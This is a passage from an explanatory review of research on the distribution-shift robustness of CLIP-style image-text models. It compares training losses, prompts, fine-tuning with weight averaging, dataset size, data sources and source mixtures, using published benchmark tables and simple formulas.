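In 2023, Feuer and colleagues trained models with the CLIP loss and with cross-entropy on increasing amounts of data from JANuS, a mixed dataset with 100 classes. The CLIP loss gave no advantage under distribution shift at any dataset size. With about half a million images or more, the cross-entropy models were more accurate under shift than the CLIP models. But human annotators had supplied some of the labels, which gave the cross-entropy models information that the captions did not provide.

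All these comparisons change both the loss and the supervision, since the cross-entropy models learn from a short list of class labels and the CLIP models learn from full captions. A better test would keep the captions and change only the loss.

### Predicting the words in a caption

One way to do this is to treat the words of the caption as labels. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, introduced a method called SuperClass, which trains an image encoder to predict which words appear in the caption. The "words" are tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text, and the vocabulary has about 49,000 of them. If xᶜ is the model's score for token c, the loss for one image is

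L = −Σᶜ ŷᶜ log( exp(xᶜ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ) )

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The target ŷᶜ is zero for tokens that are not in the caption. For those that are, it is proportional to approximately the logarithm of the total number of captions divided by the number that contain the token. A token in half of all captions gets a weight of about 0.7, and one in every ten-thousandth caption gets about 9.2, so rare and informative words count more. The method ignores word order, needs no text encoder and never compares an image with another image's caption.

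Huang and colleagues trained SuperClass and CLIP models on DataComp-1B, a public set of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs. They compared the encoders with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a frozen encoder. After 1.28 billion training examples, SuperClass reached 82.6% on ImageNet and CLIP reached 81.9%.

*CatLIP* (Mehta, Horton and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method but kept only the nouns. It mapped each noun to an entry in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and trained the encoder to predict which entries applied to the image. After further training of the whole network on ImageNet, the CatLIP model scored 84.3% and a CLIP model trained on the same web data scored 84.4%.

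Both methods show that a model can do as well on ordinary ImageNet images without a contrastive loss as with one. They don't show whether it would be as robust, because Huang and colleagues report no results on the shifted test sets and the main comparisons in *CatLIP* use other tasks. Models with equal ImageNet accuracy can differ in robustness, as OpenAI's comparison of CLIP with a ResNet-101 showed.

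Some newer training objectives change CLIP's loss but keep the contrast. *SuperCLIP* (2025) adds word classification to the contrastive loss. SigLIP uses a sigmoid loss. CLIP's usual loss trains the model to pick each image's match from all the texts in a batch, whereas the sigmoid loss treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. As Mehta and colleagues note, SigLIP still has to compute the similarity of these pairs. Training still pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so the sigmoid loss is best seen as a variant of the contrastive loss, and a robust SigLIP model would not show whether contrast is necessary.

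### Writing captions instead of matching them

The most direct evidence on necessity comes from models that learn to write captions. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, connected an image encoder to a text decoder, a network that produces a caption one token at a time. For a caption with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, image)

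so the model learns to give a high probability to each token of the real caption, given the image and the tokens before it. Other images and captions play no part in this loss.

A weakness of this method is that the decoder can often guess later words from earlier ones. For instance, it hardly needs the image to predict "Tower" after "the Eiffel". Tschannen and colleagues therefore hid the whole caption for 75% of the training examples and made the decoder predict all the tokens at once from the image. They call this mixed method CapPa.

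The researchers trained captioning and contrastive models on the same one billion English image-text pairs from WebLI, a Google collection from which duplicates of the test images had been removed. The models were similar in size, training compute and number of training examples. To compare the encoders, the researchers froze each one and trained a classifier on its outputs, using ImageNet's labelled images. One type of classifier was linear, and another used attention pooling, which also learns how to combine the encoder's outputs for different parts of the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its contrastive models were trained in batches of about 16,000 pairs.

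| Encoder and training | Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, contrastive | Linear | 80.2 | 69.2 | 73.2 | 40.3 | 51.3 |
| Smaller, CapPa | Linear | 78.3 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 22.1 | 43.7 |
| Smaller, contrastive | Attention | 82.6 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 37.2 | 50.0 |
| Smaller, plain captioning | Attention | 81.6 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 32.3 | 45.8 |
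| Smaller, CapPa | Attention | 82.0 | 72.3 | 80.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 |
| Larger, contrastive | Linear | 84.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| Larger, CapPa | Linear | 83.0 | 73.1 | 81.1 | 41.6 | 53.8 |
| Larger, contrastive | Attention | 85.9 | 76.7 | 84.9 | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| Larger, CapPa | Attention | 85.8 | 76.8 | 86.1 | 54.5 | 56.6 |

With the attention classifier, CapPa is about as robust as contrastive training. The smaller CapPa encoder is 0.6 points behind on ImageNet but 7 points ahead on ImageNet-R, and almost level on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The larger encoders have nearly identical ImageNet accuracy, and each method is slightly ahead on some of the shifted test sets.

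With the linear classifier, CapPa is clearly worse. The smaller encoder trails by 1.9 points on ImageNet, 7.6 on ObjectNet and 18.2 on ImageNet-A. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from how the encoders were trained. A contrastive model has to summarise each image in a single embedding that works with a simple dot product, which suits a linear classifier. A captioning decoder can use information from different parts of the image, so training does less to make the encoder's output suit a linear classifier.

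If this is right, the linear results understate what the CapPa encoder has learned. Replacing the linear classifier with the attention classifier raised the smaller CapPa encoder's score on ImageNet-R by 13.2 points, but raised the contrastive encoder's score by only 0.7. The CapPa encoder was frozen and both classifiers were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the encoder must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise renditions.

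The training objective still had some effect on robustness when the data were the same. Plain captioning was less accurate than CapPa on every shifted set, by 4.3 points on ObjectNet and 9.2 on ImageNet-A, although their ImageNet accuracies differed by only 0.4 points. It was also less accurate than the contrastive model on every set except ImageNet-R. But the CapPa results make it unlikely that a contrastive loss is necessary for a robust image encoder.

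This evidence doesn't extend to zero-shot classification, which is how OpenAI obtained its 2021 results. A captioning model can classify an image zero-shot by calculating each class name's probability as a caption, but this is slow, and Tschannen and colleagues found it generally less accurate than CLIP. They also trained a separate text encoder to match the frozen CapPa encoder. This raised the larger model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet to 77.5%, compared with 76.6% for a contrastive encoder given the same extra training. However, the extra training used a contrastive loss. All their scores on the shifted sets come from classifiers trained on ImageNet labels.

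## Do prompts or zero-shot use make a model robust?

OpenAI's CLIP might be robust because of how its prompts are worded, or because it was never trained on ImageNet. Researchers can test the first explanation by changing a trained model's prompts, and the second by training the model further on ImageNet.

### Changing the prompts

Fang and colleagues took a trained CLIP model and ran more than a hundred tests with different text. They varied four things:

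- The template around the class name. They used OpenAI's templates, no template at all, or one to ten random words placed around the name.
- The source of the class names, which was OpenAI's list, WordNet or both.
- The number of templates, from 1 to 80. With several templates, the model averages their text embeddings.
- The maximum number of synonyms per class (one, two or four), such as "microwave" and "microwave oven".

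The choice of prompt greatly affected accuracy. Some prompts also raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Fang and colleagues got the same rise by mixing the model's answers with random guesses, which can't make a model better at handling unfamiliar images.

Their results for label-trained models on ImageNet-Captions show how this happens. The model trained on all the labels scores 48.7% on ImageNet and 21.6% on ImageNet-R. Suppose it ignored the image half the time and picked one of the 1,000 classes at random. Those guesses would almost never be right, so both scores would roughly halve, to 24.4% and 10.8%.

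A real model with 24.4% on ImageNet would do worse than that on ImageNet-R. The models trained on 20% and 30% of the images scored 22.8% and 29.3% on ImageNet, and 8.3% and 10.8% on ImageNet-R. Interpolating between them gives

8.3 + (24.4 − 22.8) / (29.3 − 22.8) × (10.8 − 8.3) ≈ 8.9

The guessing model is therefore about 1.9 points above the trend for label-trained models, although it has learned nothing new and is half as accurate as before. Guessing leaves the ratio of ImageNet-R accuracy to ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 44%. The ratio is lower for real models with low ImageNet accuracy, for example 36% for the model trained on 20% of the images. Anything that simply spoils a model's answers, including a bad prompt, can lift it above the trend in the same way.

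*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) also found that the meaning of the extra words matters less than one might expect. It examined a method that adds GPT-written descriptions of each class to CLIP's prompts, and found that randomly chosen descriptions gave similar or better accuracy. These tests measured accuracy, not effective robustness.

Text does help in one way at test time, by letting the user name the classes a test set actually contains. One of OpenAI's two video test sets has the class "person", which ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet classifier has to combine its predictions for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver", while a CLIP user can write "person". OpenAI's original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that such custom names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains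 on a few test sets. On ObjectNet they added 2.3 points, a small part of CLIP's 39.7-point lead over the ResNet-101. Custom names can't explain CLIP's lead on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-Sketch, because those test sets have the same classes as ImageNet.

### Zero-shot classification without text

Zero-shot classification doesn't require prompts. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, used an image classifier trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of labelled images. They applied it to ImageNet with no further training, using a hand-made list matching JFT classes to ImageNet classes. The classifier was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the best zero-shot CLIP model, but had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

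Conversely, the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet-Captions classify images with prompts, as OpenAI's models do, but have no effective robustness. They are zero-shot only in the sense that they compare images with text, since they learned from ImageNet's photographs. Classifying with text is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. Robustness might instead come from not training on ImageNet.

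### What training on ImageNet does

OpenAI tested this by fitting a linear probe to its best CLIP model with ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which OpenAI equates to about three years of progress in the field. But accuracy fell on four of the shifted sets, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Among the shifted sets, it improved clearly only on ImageNetV2, the closest copy of ImageNet.

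The image encoder was frozen, so these losses came entirely from replacing the text-based classifier with one fitted to ImageNet photographs. OpenAI also trained probes on the same encoder with only a few images per class. With 16 images per class, the probe matched the zero-shot model's ImageNet accuracy but was less robust, so low ImageNet accuracy can't explain the zero-shot model's advantage.

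Andreassen and colleagues took models pretrained on large labelled datasets and measured their effective robustness after each pass through the new training data, mostly while training only the final layer. It rose, peaked and then declined, even as accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets kept improving. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models trained on ImageNet from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any stage, so partial training alone doesn't explain the peak.

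Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further, often changing the whole network. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on OpenAI's best CLIP model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row is for WiSE-FT, which averages the model's weights from before and after full fine-tuning.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average under shift |
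|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning did more damage than the linear probe, with a drop of 12.3 points on ImageNet-A. To turn these scores into effective robustness we need a baseline trend. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted one to the average of the same five shifted sets:

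logit(β(x)) = 0.76 · logit(x) − 1.49

This formula gives an effective robustness of about 38 points for the zero-shot model, 27 for the linear probe and 21 for the fully fine-tuned model. A similar formula from Andreassen and colleagues for ImageNetV2 alone gives 5.8 points for the zero-shot model and about zero for the other two. How much robustness remains after either kind of training therefore depends on the test set.

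Most of this loss comes from a rise in the accuracy expected from the trend, rather than a fall in actual accuracy. With the linear probe, expected accuracy rose by about 10 points because the model was now better at ImageNet, while average accuracy under shift fell by only 0.8 points. Training on ImageNet mainly added skill that did not carry over to the other images. Full fine-tuning had the same effect, and the model also lost 4.8 points of accuracy it already had.

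Crabbé and colleagues compared zero-shot and fine-tuned versions of CLIP models trained on several datasets and found that fine-tuned models typically keep about half of their effective robustness. For example, a fine-tuned vision transformer from OpenAI scored 81% on ImageNet and averaged 55% under shift. The same architecture trained only on ImageNet scored 80% and 41%. But a ResNet-50 first trained on YFCC images kept no effective robustness after fine-tuning. It scored 69% and 30%, almost exactly the same as a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet.

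### Averaging the weights

Fine-tuning need not cost so much accuracy under shift. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model, including the classifier made from text embeddings, and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, WiSE-FT uses

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5, the value used in the table. The averaged model beats both of its parents on ImageNet and on every shifted set, and is no slower than either.

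This is surprising because averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally gives a model no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high for every weighted average of the two. To find an explanation, Wortsman and colleagues studied a linear probe, a simpler case in which averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The models often disagree, and the zero-shot model is more confident on the shifted sets while the fine-tuned one is more confident on ImageNet. The average therefore tends to follow whichever model is more reliable on the images being classified.

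The averaged model's effective robustness is about 28 points on the five sets and 1.8 on ImageNetV2, still lower than the zero-shot model's. The averaged model is more accurate on every dataset, but it gains more on ImageNet than on the others.

The method also worked on a vision transformer pretrained on JFT's labels. With α at 0.8, accuracy under shift was 2.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model's, and ImageNet accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce robustness, and the method can partly restore it, even in models that weren't trained on captions.

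Ordinary fine-tuning is also hard to control. In one comparison on a smaller CLIP model, switching between two learning rates changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy under distribution shift by as much as 8 points. Someone choosing settings by ImageNet accuracy alone would not notice the larger difference.

### More recent methods

Later methods have improved only slightly on weight averaging. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on the smaller CLIP model. Averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, the zero-shot model scored 59.5%, ordinary fine-tuning 59.1%, WiSE-FT 64.4% and the paper's own method 64.6%. The paper's method also scored 1.2 points higher than WiSE-FT on ImageNet. *TRACER* (2026) reports scores for another new method that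 average 65.5% on the same four sets.

Morelli and colleagues also examined what fine-tuning changes inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each image embedding into a few active features out of a large set, on the zero-shot model. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the original features were still active. They then added a simple penalty to the training loss,

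λ ‖r₁ − r₀‖²

where r₀ and r₁ are an image's embeddings before and after fine-tuning and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This kept 67% of the features and reached 64.5% under shift, almost as good as their full method. Preserving the embeddings evidently protects robustness, but the count of surviving features is a poor guide to how much. WiSE-FT kept only 43% of them and was just as accurate under shift.

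Staying accurate on the pretraining task is not enough to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning either. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, while still training it on ImageNet images. The model kept most of its ImageNet accuracy (63%, compared with 39% without the ImageNet images), but it kept no more effective robustness than it did without them.

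Fine-tuning on a small dataset can do much greater harm. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one ImageNet-related test set at a time and tested them on the others. The average accuracy of a CLIP model pretrained on two billion LAION images fell from 53.5% to 16.1%. The training settings caused part of the drop. In a related experiment, a different optimiser with a much lower learning rate reduced the average drop in accuracy from 38.1 points to 4.8.

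### Where the robustness comes from

Zero-shot use preserves robustness, but how much a model has to preserve depends on its pretraining. Crabbé and colleagues list three sets of ResNet-50 CLIP models that all classify images zero-shot in the same way. By their formula, effective robustness is about zero for the best model trained on ImageNet-Captions, 7 points for one trained on YFCC and 14 for one trained on Conceptual 12M. The last two models were both trained on data other than ImageNet, so avoiding ImageNet can't explain the difference between them.

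This also helps to explain why large training sets seemed to improve robustness so little before CLIP. As OpenAI pointed out, researchers usually tested and released models trained on them only after fine-tuning the models on ImageNet. That fine-tuning could have removed much of the robustness gained from pretraining, especially on ImageNetV2. A fair comparison of pretraining datasets therefore has to test the models before any fine-tuning, or give all of them the same fine-tuning.

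## Does the amount of data matter, or where it comes from?

OpenAI's training set for CLIP was about 300 times as large as ImageNet and came from different sources, so either its size or its content could explain CLIP's robustness. Researchers can separate the two by training on random subsets of one dataset, which changes the size but not the mix of images, or by training on similar amounts of data from different sources.

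### Random subsets of one dataset

Taori and colleagues repeatedly halved the ImageNet training set, down to a thirty-second of its size. Models trained on the smaller subsets were less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but their effective robustness did not change. The same happened when they trained models on only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested every model on the same 125 classes.

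Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 containing 1% to 80% of the training images. They tested the models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.2, a later recreation of it, and a single straight line relating the two accuracies explained 99% of the variation. Subsets of a satellite image collection gave the same result.

If models trained on small and large samples from one population fall on the same trend, a larger sample alone can't raise a model above that trend. Fang and colleagues also ruled out training set size as the explanation for CLIP's robustness.

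A simple mathematical model by Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, suggests why size has no effect on the trend. Each example is a list of d numbers with one of two labels, and the classifier is linear. The training examples of the two classes lie in opposite directions, θ and −θ, with random noise added, and r is the ratio of signal to noise. Two test sets have their own directions, θ₁ and θ₂, and their own ratios, r₁ and r₂. When d and the number of training examples n are both large, the two accuracies are approximately

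probit(acc₁) = cos(θ₁, θ) · r₁ · r √(n/d) / ξ

probit(acc₂) = cos(θ₂, θ) · r₂ · r √(n/d) / ξ

where ξ stands for the randomness that the training method adds. The cosines measure how closely the training data resemble each test set. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

probit(acc₂) / probit(acc₁) = cos(θ₂, θ) · r₂ / ( cos(θ₁, θ) · r₁ )

The number of examples, the noise in the training data and the training method have all cancelled out. Suppose a model scores 69.1% on the first test set and 59.9% on the second, which are probits of 0.5 and 0.25. Four times as much data doubles both probits and raises the accuracies to 84.1% and 69.1%. The model improves on both test sets but stays on the same line. The slope of the line changes only if θ, the direction of the training data, changes.

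### When size could still matter

The subsets in these experiments are random, so a small one has the same mix of images as the full set. In practice, people often enlarge a dataset by adding new kinds of image. Taori and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why some models with very large training sets gained effective robustness. They also suggest that more data may improve robustness only once a model is nearly perfect on the original images. They could not test this because their subsets were all smaller than ImageNet.

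The argument is also weaker for models trained on one dataset and then another. Miller and colleagues point out that data from another population can contain information about the shift, which may put a model on a different trend. Pretraining on ImageNet had this effect for a task with wildlife photographs but not for one with satellite images.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, studied the wildlife task using models pretrained on subsets of ImageNet or iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They fine-tuned the models on about 129,000 pictures from automatic cameras and tested them on pictures from other cameras. Here the amount of pretraining data did matter. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave almost no benefit. Models pretrained on 25,000 images were much more robust than models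 without pretraining, but less robust than those pretrained on more images. For a given number of images, ImageNet and iNaturalist produced similar robustness.

This result is compatible with the subset experiments, even though they would suggest the opposite. A model with hardly any pretraining is almost the same as one trained from scratch, so robustness has to approach the from-scratch level as the pretraining set shrinks. Zero-shot CLIP models have no fine-tuning stage, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

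### Six sources compared

Fang and colleagues had compared only two sources of image-text pairs, ImageNet-Captions and YFCC. Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to six:

| Dataset | Origin | Image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr photographs with users' text | 14.8 million |
| LAION | Web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 15.5 million |
| Conceptual 12M | Web pages | 9.6 million |
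| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | 11.9 million |
| Shutterstock | Stock photographs and illustrations | 15.5 million |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million |

The LAION set is a random sample of a much larger collection. Conceptual 12M has fewer than 12 million pairs here, presumably because some images were no longer online.

The researchers trained separate CLIP models on each source, all with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They varied the number of image-text pairs and the length of training to get models with a range of accuracies, then plotted each model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on each shifted test set. This gave a separate trend for each source, so they could compare sources of different sizes.

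The ranking of the sources depended on the test set:

- On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same trend.
- On ImageNet-Sketch, Shutterstock was best.
- On ObjectNet, RedCaps was the most robust.
- On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual 12M and Shutterstock were well ahead of the other three.

No source was best on every test set. Careful curation did not guarantee robustness, since the Wikipedia data did not outperform sources with much less filtering. The shared trend on ImageNetV2 means only that the sources don't differ there. The models could still have effective robustness, which is measured against the trend for ImageNet-trained models.

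These differences between sources are strong evidence against size as the main cause. YFCC, LAION and Shutterstock have almost equal numbers of pairs, and the models trained on them share an architecture and a loss function, but the models' trends differ on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Some of the rankings have plausible explanations: Shutterstock has many drawings, and RedCaps consists mostly of photographs posted by ordinary users, which may resemble the home photographs in ObjectNet. But the sources differ in their captions as well as their images, so we can't tell from the experiment which produced the differences.

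Measuring robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy may also favour some data sources. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that a single reference test set is misleading when models learned from different data. A model trained on LAION may recognise images like those in LAION well but ImageNet's photographs less well, which makes its accuracy on other images look surprisingly high for its ImageNet accuracy. When Shi and colleagues also accounted for accuracy on test sets that resembled the other training data, the robustness advantage of CLIP-like models shrank.

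### Robustness and data efficiency

A source's effective robustness is different from its data efficiency, which is how fast accuracy grows with more examples from that source. In a plot of accuracy under distribution shift against ImageNet accuracy, the source determines which line a model is on, and data efficiency determines how quickly the model moves along that line as it trains on more examples. A source could therefore give good robustness but need very many examples to produce an accurate model.

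In the mathematical model above, noise in the training data affects efficiency but not robustness. Halving r, the ratio of signal to noise, leaves the slope unchanged but quadruples the number of examples needed to reach the same accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues measured data efficiency by training on subsets of 1 million to 15 million pairs. The six sources differed widely in efficiency, and the differences depended on the test set. For example, LAION and Conceptual 12M had similar effective robustness on all four shifts, but their accuracy differed when the subsets were small. They describe these results as preliminary because they did little tuning of the training settings.

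Adding data improves accuracy on some skills too slowly to be much of a solution. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that even CLIP models trained on two billion LAION pairs remain far below human performance on negation and spatial relations, which captions rarely express.

### From 15 million pairs to two billion

The six-source experiments used at most 4% as many pairs as OpenAI did. Nguyen and colleagues considered it too expensive to repeat them at full scale, but gave three reasons to expect the same results with more data, which vary in strength:

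- OpenAI's CLIP models follow regular trends as they get larger. But OpenAI trained them all on the same 400 million pairs, so this is evidence about the size of the model and not the size of the dataset.
- The developers of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of the CLIP training code, reported that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same robustness trend as OpenAI's. This is more relevant, but it can't be true of every source on every test set, because the six sources have different trends.
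- Miller and colleagues found that models trained on 1% of a dataset stay on its trend. That is a similar reduction in size, but the experiment used small images in ten classes.

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of dataset size directly in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. They trained open CLIP models on 80 million, 400 million and about two billion LAION pairs, and also varied the size of the image encoder and the number of examples seen in training, counting repeats. To check that the 400 million pairs were comparable to the larger set, they trained a model on a random 400 million of the two billion. It scored 63.6% on ImageNet, against 63.4% for the model trained on the original 400 million.

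The table compares models with the same encoder and similar ImageNet accuracy. ViT-B/32 is a small vision transformer and ViT-L/14 a larger one. The last column is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Encoder | Distinct pairs | Training examples | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 80 million | 13 billion | 56.5 | 42.2 |
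| ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 3 billion | 57.1 | 41.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 3 billion | 57.4 | 42.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 13 billion | 73.1 | 63.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 13 billion | 73.1 | 64.6 |

For the smaller encoder, training on 25 times as many distinct image-text pairs barely changed accuracy under shift when ImageNet accuracy was about the same. For the larger encoder, five times as many pairs changed it by 0.8 points. We would expect both results from the subset experiments.

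The size of the encoder had a larger effect. A ViT-L/14 trained on 80 million pairs scored 64.0% on ImageNet and 52.2% under shift, while a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million scored 64.1% and 50.1%. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (Li, Xie and Cubuk, 2024), which used subsets of Google's WebLI collection ranging from 10 million to 3.4 billion pairs, also found that larger vision transformers did better than smaller ones with the same ImageNet accuracy on most of the shifted sets. On four of those sets, accuracy had a nearly linear relationship with ImageNet accuracy, and ImageNet-A was again the exception.

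Longer training can also move a model off the trend. When Li and colleagues increased the number of passes through 25 million image-text pairs from 16 to 32, accuracy improved on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A but not on ImageNet. The trends for web data are therefore less exact than the CIFAR-10 results suggest, but the number of distinct pairs still has little effect on them.

More data can still increase effective robustness in percentage points if accuracy under shift rises faster with ImageNet accuracy for models trained on that source than for ImageNet-trained models. A ViT-B/32 trained on 80 million LAION pairs scored 56.4% on ImageNet and 43.0% under shift. With two billion pairs, it scored 66.5% and 52.5%. Both training runs used 34 billion examples, counting repeats. By the baseline formula of Crabbé and colleagues, effective robustness rose from about 21 points to 25.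 The smaller set already provided most of the advantage, and the extra data increased it by moving the model further along the same trend.

The source of the data also affects how much a model gains from additional computing power. Cherti and colleagues fitted the error rate E to the total training compute C with

E = k · C⁻ᵃ

where a larger exponent a means faster improvement. On ImageNet, a was 0.11 for LAION models and 0.16 for OpenAI's. On the shifted sets it was 0.13 and 0.24, so ten times as much compute would cut the error by about 26% with LAION data and 42% with OpenAI's. LAION had the advantage in retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a caption. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data caused these differences, because the architectures were the same and the training methods similar. They had only a few OpenAI models to fit, so the exact exponents are uncertain.

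*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the pattern with many more measurements. It compared three public web datasets of 1.4 billion pairs each. ImageNet accuracy improved faster with DataComp than with Re-LAION, a cleaned-up version of LAION, and DFN was better than both. DataComp matched the scaling of OpenAI's data on ImageNet, while Re-LAION fell behind. These are mainly differences in data efficiency, meaning that a model can learn much more from one dataset than from another of the same size.

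Models trained on data from different sources still differ on particular test sets at web scale. Of the encoders that Cherti and colleagues trained on two billion LAION image-text pairs for the full 34 billion examples, the largest scored 78.0% on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues measured 76.6% for OpenAI's best CLIP model. The two models score within a point of each other on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but the LAION model scores 5.7 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 18.5 points lower on ImageNet-A. The data may not explain all of either gap, because OpenAI's model has a smaller encoder and takes in higher-resolution images.

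## What happens when data sources are mixed?

No single source produced the most robust models on every shifted test set, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether mixing the six sources they had compared would combine the strengths of each. On the test sets where the sources differed, the mixtures were always less robust than the best source alone.

### Mixing YFCC and LAION

"Quality Not Quantity" (Nguyen et al., 2022) first mixed YFCC and LAION. Models trained on LAION are much more robust on ImageNet-R than models trained on YFCC. To hold the size of the training set fixed, the paper drew 7.5 million image-text pairs from each source and trained CLIP models on the combined 15 million. When accuracy on ImageNet-R is plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, the trend for these models lies between the trends for models trained on 15 million pairs from YFCC alone and from LAION alone.

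Training on all the data from both sources, about 30 million pairs, gave nearly the same trend as training on the smaller mixture. Adding YFCC to LAION therefore lowers a model's effective robustness on ImageNet-R, even though the training set still contains every LAION pair. The model may still become more accurate, because its training set is larger.

Nguyen and colleagues then varied the ratio of YFCC to LAION while keeping the total at 15 million pairs. As LAION's share grew, the trend moved smoothly from YFCC's to LAION's. Mixtures of YFCC and RedCaps behaved the same way. An equal mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on each shift than the best single source for that shift.

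The effect doesn't depend on captions or the contrastive loss. Nguyen and colleagues also trained ordinary ResNet classifiers on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes to CIFAR-10. Every training set had 50,000 images, and the mixtures again gave trends between those of the two sources.

### Predicting a mixture's trend without training on it

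Finding a good mixture by trial and error takes a lot of compute because each candidate needs its own training run. One of OpenAI's ResNet-based CLIP models took 18 days to train on 592 GPUs. Nguyen and colleagues found that an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, can estimate a mixture's robustness with less compute.

One experiment combined a CLIP model trained on YFCC with another trained on LAION, each taken after the same number of passes through its data. For each test image, the ensemble averaged the two models' scores for each class and chose the class with the highest average. Its accuracies fell on the same trend as those of a single model trained on equal amounts of YFCC and LAION.

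The method also worked when one of the models was trained on a mixture. One ensemble combined a model trained on 5 million YFCC and 5 million LAION pairs with a model trained on 5 million from Conceptual 12M. It fell on the same trend as a model trained on all 15 million pairs. An ensemble of six models, one per source, predicted the trend of the six-source mixture.

Someone with one trained model per source can therefore compare many mixtures without further training. But the ensemble predicts only the trend, not the data efficiency of the mixture.

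Developers of language models also have to choose how to mix data sources. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) lists several ways to predict good mixtures from small training runs, such as fitting scaling laws, using small proxy models to set the proportions, and treating the choice as a regression problem.

### Why the trend falls in between

The linear model from the previous section gives an explanation. A training example with label y, which is +1 or −1, has the form

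x = yθ + (‖θ‖/r) z

where θ is the direction of the training data, r is the ratio of signal to noise, and z is random noise. Training produces a linear classifier θ̂, which predicts the sign of x · θ̂. The simplest training method averages yx over all n examples. The result is the true direction plus a random error,

θ̂ = θ + (ξ‖θ‖ / (r√n)) z′

where z′ is fresh noise and ξ is 1 for simple averaging and takes other values for other training methods.

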